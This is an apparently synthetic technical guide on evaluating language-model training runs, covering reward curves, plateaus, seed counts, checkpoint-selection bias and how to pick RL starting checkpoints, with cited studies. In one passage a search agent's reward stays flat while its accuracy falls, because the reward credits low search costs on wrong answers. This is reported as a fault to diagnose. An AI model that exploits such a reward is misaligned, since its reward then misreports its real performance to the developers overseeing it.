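A developer choosing between models can use training reward to check whether a run is learning, held-out accuracy to decide which model is better, and the variance between runs to judge whether the difference is large enough to act on. Picking the mixture with the highest reward curve means deciding which model is better by training reward instead of held-out accuracy.

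Before training, the developer should decide which tests count and how to weight them, how to pick a checkpoint from each run, and how many seeds to run. Seeing the scores first could bias these choices.

### Reading the curves together

During a run, the developer tests saved checkpoints on fixed problems from the training sources and from other domains.

| Training reward | Held-out tests | Likely causes | Next check |
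|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Both rise | General learning, or better formatting and fewer unfinished answers | Rescore the answers without regard to format, and keep training |
| Rises | Cross-domain accuracy falls | A narrow strategy, memorised answers or a flawed reward | Regrade a sample of training answers, and see whether accuracy on the training sources fell too |
| Flat | Both rise | The sampler supplies harder problems as the model improves, or noise hides a small rise | Track reward on a fixed set of training problems |
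| Flat | Both flat | The model has mastered the task, the task is out of reach, or the program cuts off or misreads answers | Count the groups that are all right, all wrong and mixed, and read some answers |

Regrading matters because a flawed reward can look just like over-optimisation. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's reward held at about 0.50 while the share of its answers that matched the reference fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The reward gave extra credit for things like low search costs, even when the answer was wrong. Other mistakes can produce the same curves. Verma's guide lists training the model to reproduce text that its tools returned, and formatting prompts differently in training and testing. If regrading finds no fault in the reward and the set-up is sound, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint or add the neglected domain to the mixture.

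A short dip or flat stretch is not enough reason to stop. Verma estimates that reward lagged the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps in these runs, and advises developers to measure the lag in their own.

### When a plateau is a success

When Verma trained a model on GSM8K with GRPO, accuracy climbed quickly and then levelled off at 94 to 95 per cent. Verma counts such a run as a success. It has made most of the gains available on the task, and changing the settings to gain more mostly adds noise. Stopping at the plateau also avoids the narrowing that can come with further training.

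This reading depends on where the curve levels off. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters improved on GSM8K, but its reward stayed near zero on competition mathematics because the problems were too hard for it. A model with 3 billion parameters improved on both. A token limit can also cause a plateau. In Verma's first run on a number puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024, about 3 per cent were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3.

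Some low plateaus have no obvious cause. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) trained a model to predict individual people's opinions. Average accuracy over three seeds rose from 21.4 to 25.0 per cent in the first 150 steps, but only to 25.4 per cent in the next 150. The model was still far from mastering the task, and about 40 per cent of groups still had mixed rewards at the end, so GRPO still had something to learn from.

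Verma suggests telling a finished run from one starved of training signal by checking whether the answers within groups still vary in reward. That test is weak at high accuracy. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time gets all eight answers right in 66 per cent of groups, even if every problem is equally hard. Checking whether the uniform groups are all right or all wrong is more useful, but even a large share of all-wrong groups does not necessarily mean that the model has stopped learning. A 32-billion-parameter model training on hard competition problems had zero reward and zero loss on about 70 per cent of its steps. Verma was about to stop the run, then noticed that reward averaged 0.48 on the steps with mixed groups, where the model was learning.

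Training can also remain useful after reward plateaus. The model trained on a single problem about wind pressure kept improving on other problems after it had nearly mastered its own. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) proposes another way to continue: starting the model partway through a failed answer, so that a problem it normally solves becomes difficult again. The step at which reward saturates is therefore a good time to check the held-out tests, and saturation is a reason to stop only if those results are flat too.

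### A worked choice between two mixtures

Suppose mixture A ends with a training reward of 0.82 and a cross-domain accuracy of 48 per cent, and mixture B with 0.74 and 52 per cent. Both rewards rose steadily, so both runs were learning. The 0.08 difference in reward does not help in choosing between the mixtures, because the two averages come from different problems.

B leads by 4 points on the test that matters. Suppose the paired differences between seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points. The interval formula from the previous section then gives:

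| Seeds per mixture | B's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 ± 7.5 | −3.5 to 11.5 |
| 5 | 4 ± 3.7 | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| 12 | 4 ± 1.9 | 2.1 to 5.9 |

With three seeds, A could still be the better mixture by 3.5 points. If the two were equal, a gap of at least 4 points would appear about 15 per cent of the time. If the mixtures cost the same, a developer who has to decide that day should still take B, because it is more likely to be better. Anyone with time should run more seeds before claiming that B transfers better. In *DataFlex-RL*, a method that led after three seeds had fallen behind after twelve.

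With five seeds, the interval excludes zero, so the developer can choose B with some confidence, though its lead may still be tiny. If B is more expensive to train and must gain at least 2 points to justify the expense, five seeds are too few to show that it does, but twelve would be enough if the average and the spread stayed the same. The developer should fix the number of seeds in advance, because testing after three and again after five raises the chance of a false positive.

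If the model will only face problems like those it trained on, cross-domain accuracy doesn't matter. A's training reward is still not enough reason to choose it. Both models have to answer the same unseen problems of this kind, in the proportions that users will bring. If A scores 78 per cent and B scores 74, A leads by 4 points, and that lead needs its own confidence interval.

Many models will face both kinds of problem. If in-domain accuracy has weight $w$ and cross-domain accuracy has weight $1-w$, A's advantage is $4w - 4(1-w) = 8w - 4$ points, so A is better only when $w$ is above one half. The developer should calculate the weighted score for each seed and then an interval for the paired differences, because comparing two separate intervals would ignore any tendency for the same seeds to do well on both tests.

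### How choosing inflates a score

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation score selects partly for ability and partly for luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each answers 500 questions once with about 50 per cent accuracy. If half the variance comes from randomness in the model's answers, as in the pattern described earlier, that randomness gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The highest of the ten scores will then be, on average, about 2.4 points above their mean. Trying 20 training recipes with ten checkpoints each gives 200 candidates, and the expected gap grows to 4.3 points even if all of them are equally good. Every further round of tuning on the same questions adds candidates.

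Choosing still works if the candidates really differ. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of their true accuracies and $\sigma$ that of the test error. If both are roughly normal, the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

For ten candidates and $\sigma = 1.6$ points, the lead over the average candidate is:

| True spread, $\tau$ | Apparent lead | Real lead |
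|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Checkpoints from one short run can be close to the top of this table. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 fine-tuning runs, most of them in mathematics. They split the test questions in half and chose the best checkpoint on one half. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by 0.05 on the other. In a separate comparison, choosing by accuracy on about 310 independent questions beat choosing by validation loss by 0.71 points, but beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35.

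Keeping the last checkpoint is therefore a reasonable default for short runs without a clear peak, but a poor one for runs like those in *ARMOR*, where accuracy fell long before training ended.

Small tests make the inflation worse. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7 per cent on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6 per cent on 500. The inflation does not always occur. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeated its choice of checkpoint over 200 random splits of the test prompts, and the held-out scores matched the published ones.

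In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared rules for selecting checkpoints in reinforcement learning. They trained three models with up to about 1 billion parameters on three mathematics datasets, with three seeds each, and saved ten checkpoints per run. Averaged over all models, datasets and four tests, the checkpoints with the highest training reward scored 18.4 per cent, those with the highest validation reward 18.5, and the last ones 18.7. None of these simple rules had a reliable advantage.

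The team's own rule uses the reward on only the training problems where the model was least certain, and it averaged 19.9 across the four tests. About 93 per cent of its lead over the last checkpoint comes from MATH-500, which the team had used to tune the rule, and AMC 2023, which has 50 problems. On the other two tests, the lead averages less than 0.2 points.

### One domain for choosing and another for reporting

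The remedy for lucky choices is to report the score on questions that were not used to make the choice. *SPG* (2025) describes reporting each model's best checkpoint as common practice in reinforcement learning for language models. It also reports a check in which checkpoints were chosen on half of each test set and accuracy was measured on the other half. Its method still scored higher than the methods it was compared with.

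Choosing on one half of a test and reporting on the other keeps luck on particular questions from inflating the reported score. But both halves come from the same source, so a habit that suits that source will still raise the score on both. To measure transfer, the developer needs to choose on one domain and report on another. After training on mathematics and code, for instance, the developer could choose on science questions and report on logic puzzles.

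This practice comes from research on image classifiers. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) distinguishes three ways to choose a model:

- Use held-out examples from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain is similar.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, train on the rest, and average the accuracy on the domains left out.
- Use examples from the test domain itself, which the paper calls an oracle because it gives the developer information that a real user would not have.

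Choosing models on the test domain, known as oracle selection, can change a study's conclusions. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) recounts that most of the gains from specialised methods on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, vanished when researchers stopped doing this. Its own experiments use a separate domain to choose models. *OoD-Bench* (2021) does the same, partly because leaving out each domain in turn multiplies the number of training runs. For reinforcement learning on five domains, leaving out each in turn would take five runs for each candidate mixture.

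If a separate choosing domain has little in common with the tasks that matter, the model that scores best on it may not be the best at those tasks. Using several choosing domains reduces this risk. The reporting domain is a fair test of generalisation only as long as nobody acts on its scores. A developer who changes the mixture after seeing a poor result there has used it as a choosing domain, and needs a new reporting domain for the next report.

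### Final and chosen checkpoints in ParetoRSI-Gym

In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve small language models in five domains at once (mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code) by picking public training data. Over five rounds, an agent assembled data, fine-tuned a model and saw its scores on a set of proxy tests. The agents could use these scores to make choices, but the team reported results on separate generalisation tests that the agents never saw. The training was supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but the problem of which checkpoint to keep is the same.

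For Claude Code with Opus 5, the final checkpoints gained an average of 1.0 point over the starting models across three models and five domains, and the checkpoints with the best proxy scores gained 2.3 points. For Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gains were 0.3 and 0.6 points. The table shows Claude Code's results on Qwen3-4B-Base, in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code | Average |
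|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.3 | 31.9 | 39.4 | 24.5 | 65.0 | 45.2 |
| Final round | 58.7 | 30.1 | 40.8 | 22.7 | 70.5 | 44.5 |
| Best proxy score | 61.0 | 33.3 | 43.7 | 24.5 | 71.9 | 46.9 |

On average, the chosen checkpoint scored higher than the starting model, while the final model scored lower. Part of this could be due to chance, since the final mathematics score had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across seeds. Even at the chosen checkpoint, the mathematics score had fallen by more than 4 points, despite the higher average.

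Wang and colleagues say that the agents tend to peak before training ends, because the best proxy score came before the last round in seven of nine set-ups. This is weak evidence, since if the scores from the five rounds were in random order, the best would come before the last round in 7.2 of nine set-ups on average. The generalisation tests provide better evidence. The final checkpoint scored lower than the one with the best proxy score in 24 of the 35 comparisons that could have shown a difference. The other 10 comparisons came from two set-ups in which these were the same checkpoint.

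Choosing among candidates helped here but not in the runs that Chang and colleagues studied, probably because these candidates differed more. Each round used new data, and one round lowered a model's mathematics score by 20 points. The proxy and generalisation tests were also closely related. In four of the five domains, they used different questions from the same benchmark, so the result is better evidence that the choice carries over to new questions than to new kinds of task.

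The best round for a single domain was almost never the round with the best proxy score, and a single model kept for all five domains scored an average of 2.0 points per domain below each domain's best round. That average overstates the real loss, because the team picked each domain's best round using the same tests it used to report results.

### Choosing where reinforcement learning starts

Developers also choose a checkpoint before reinforcement learning begins, usually the one with the highest accuracy after supervised fine-tuning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that this checkpoint may not lead to the best model after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models on different amounts and kinds of mathematical reasoning examples, trained them with GRPO, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Eight passes over the same examples,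 instead of two, gave a better score after fine-tuning but a worse one after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples raised scores quickly but limited later gains.

They then asked which measurements taken after fine-tuning best predicted the final ranking. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect prediction. Held-out loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to worked solutions that were not in its training data.

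| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Which examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Which examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The loss column is blank where the training datasets differed, because a model's loss then depends partly on how closely the validation solutions resemble its training data.

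Pass@64 may predict better because it counts problems that the model can solve but rarely does. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem. If $c$ of $n$ answers are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A problem with 8 correct answers out of 256 adds 0.03 to the pass@1 total and about 0.90 to the pass@64 total. GRPO can reinforce those rare correct answers.

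The evidence is limited because every benchmark was mathematical and each final score was the best from several runs and checkpoints, which favours recipes with more variable results. Qwen3-4B was also an exception, as its scores after fine-tuning seemed unrelated to its scores after reinforcement learning.

Results on code are mixed. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that pass@1 before reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of −0.75 with the best later pass@10 on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have picked the worst starting point. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the rankings before and after reinforcement learning were identical.

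Some developers consider more than average accuracy when choosing a checkpoint. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on a trillion-parameter model, uses pass@k at large $k$ to find the checkpoint with the most potential. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) uses pass@k and answer length. It compares reinforcement learning runs that started from versions of a 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for 1, 8 and 16 passes. The 16-pass version had a higher pass@1 than the 8-pass version before reinforcement learning, but it collapsed during training, as did the 1-pass version.

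Pass@64 requires many answers per problem, so Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding candidates that have both low accuracy and high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. They advise against using short reinforcement learning runs instead, because the model that improves fastest at first may not finish with the highest score.
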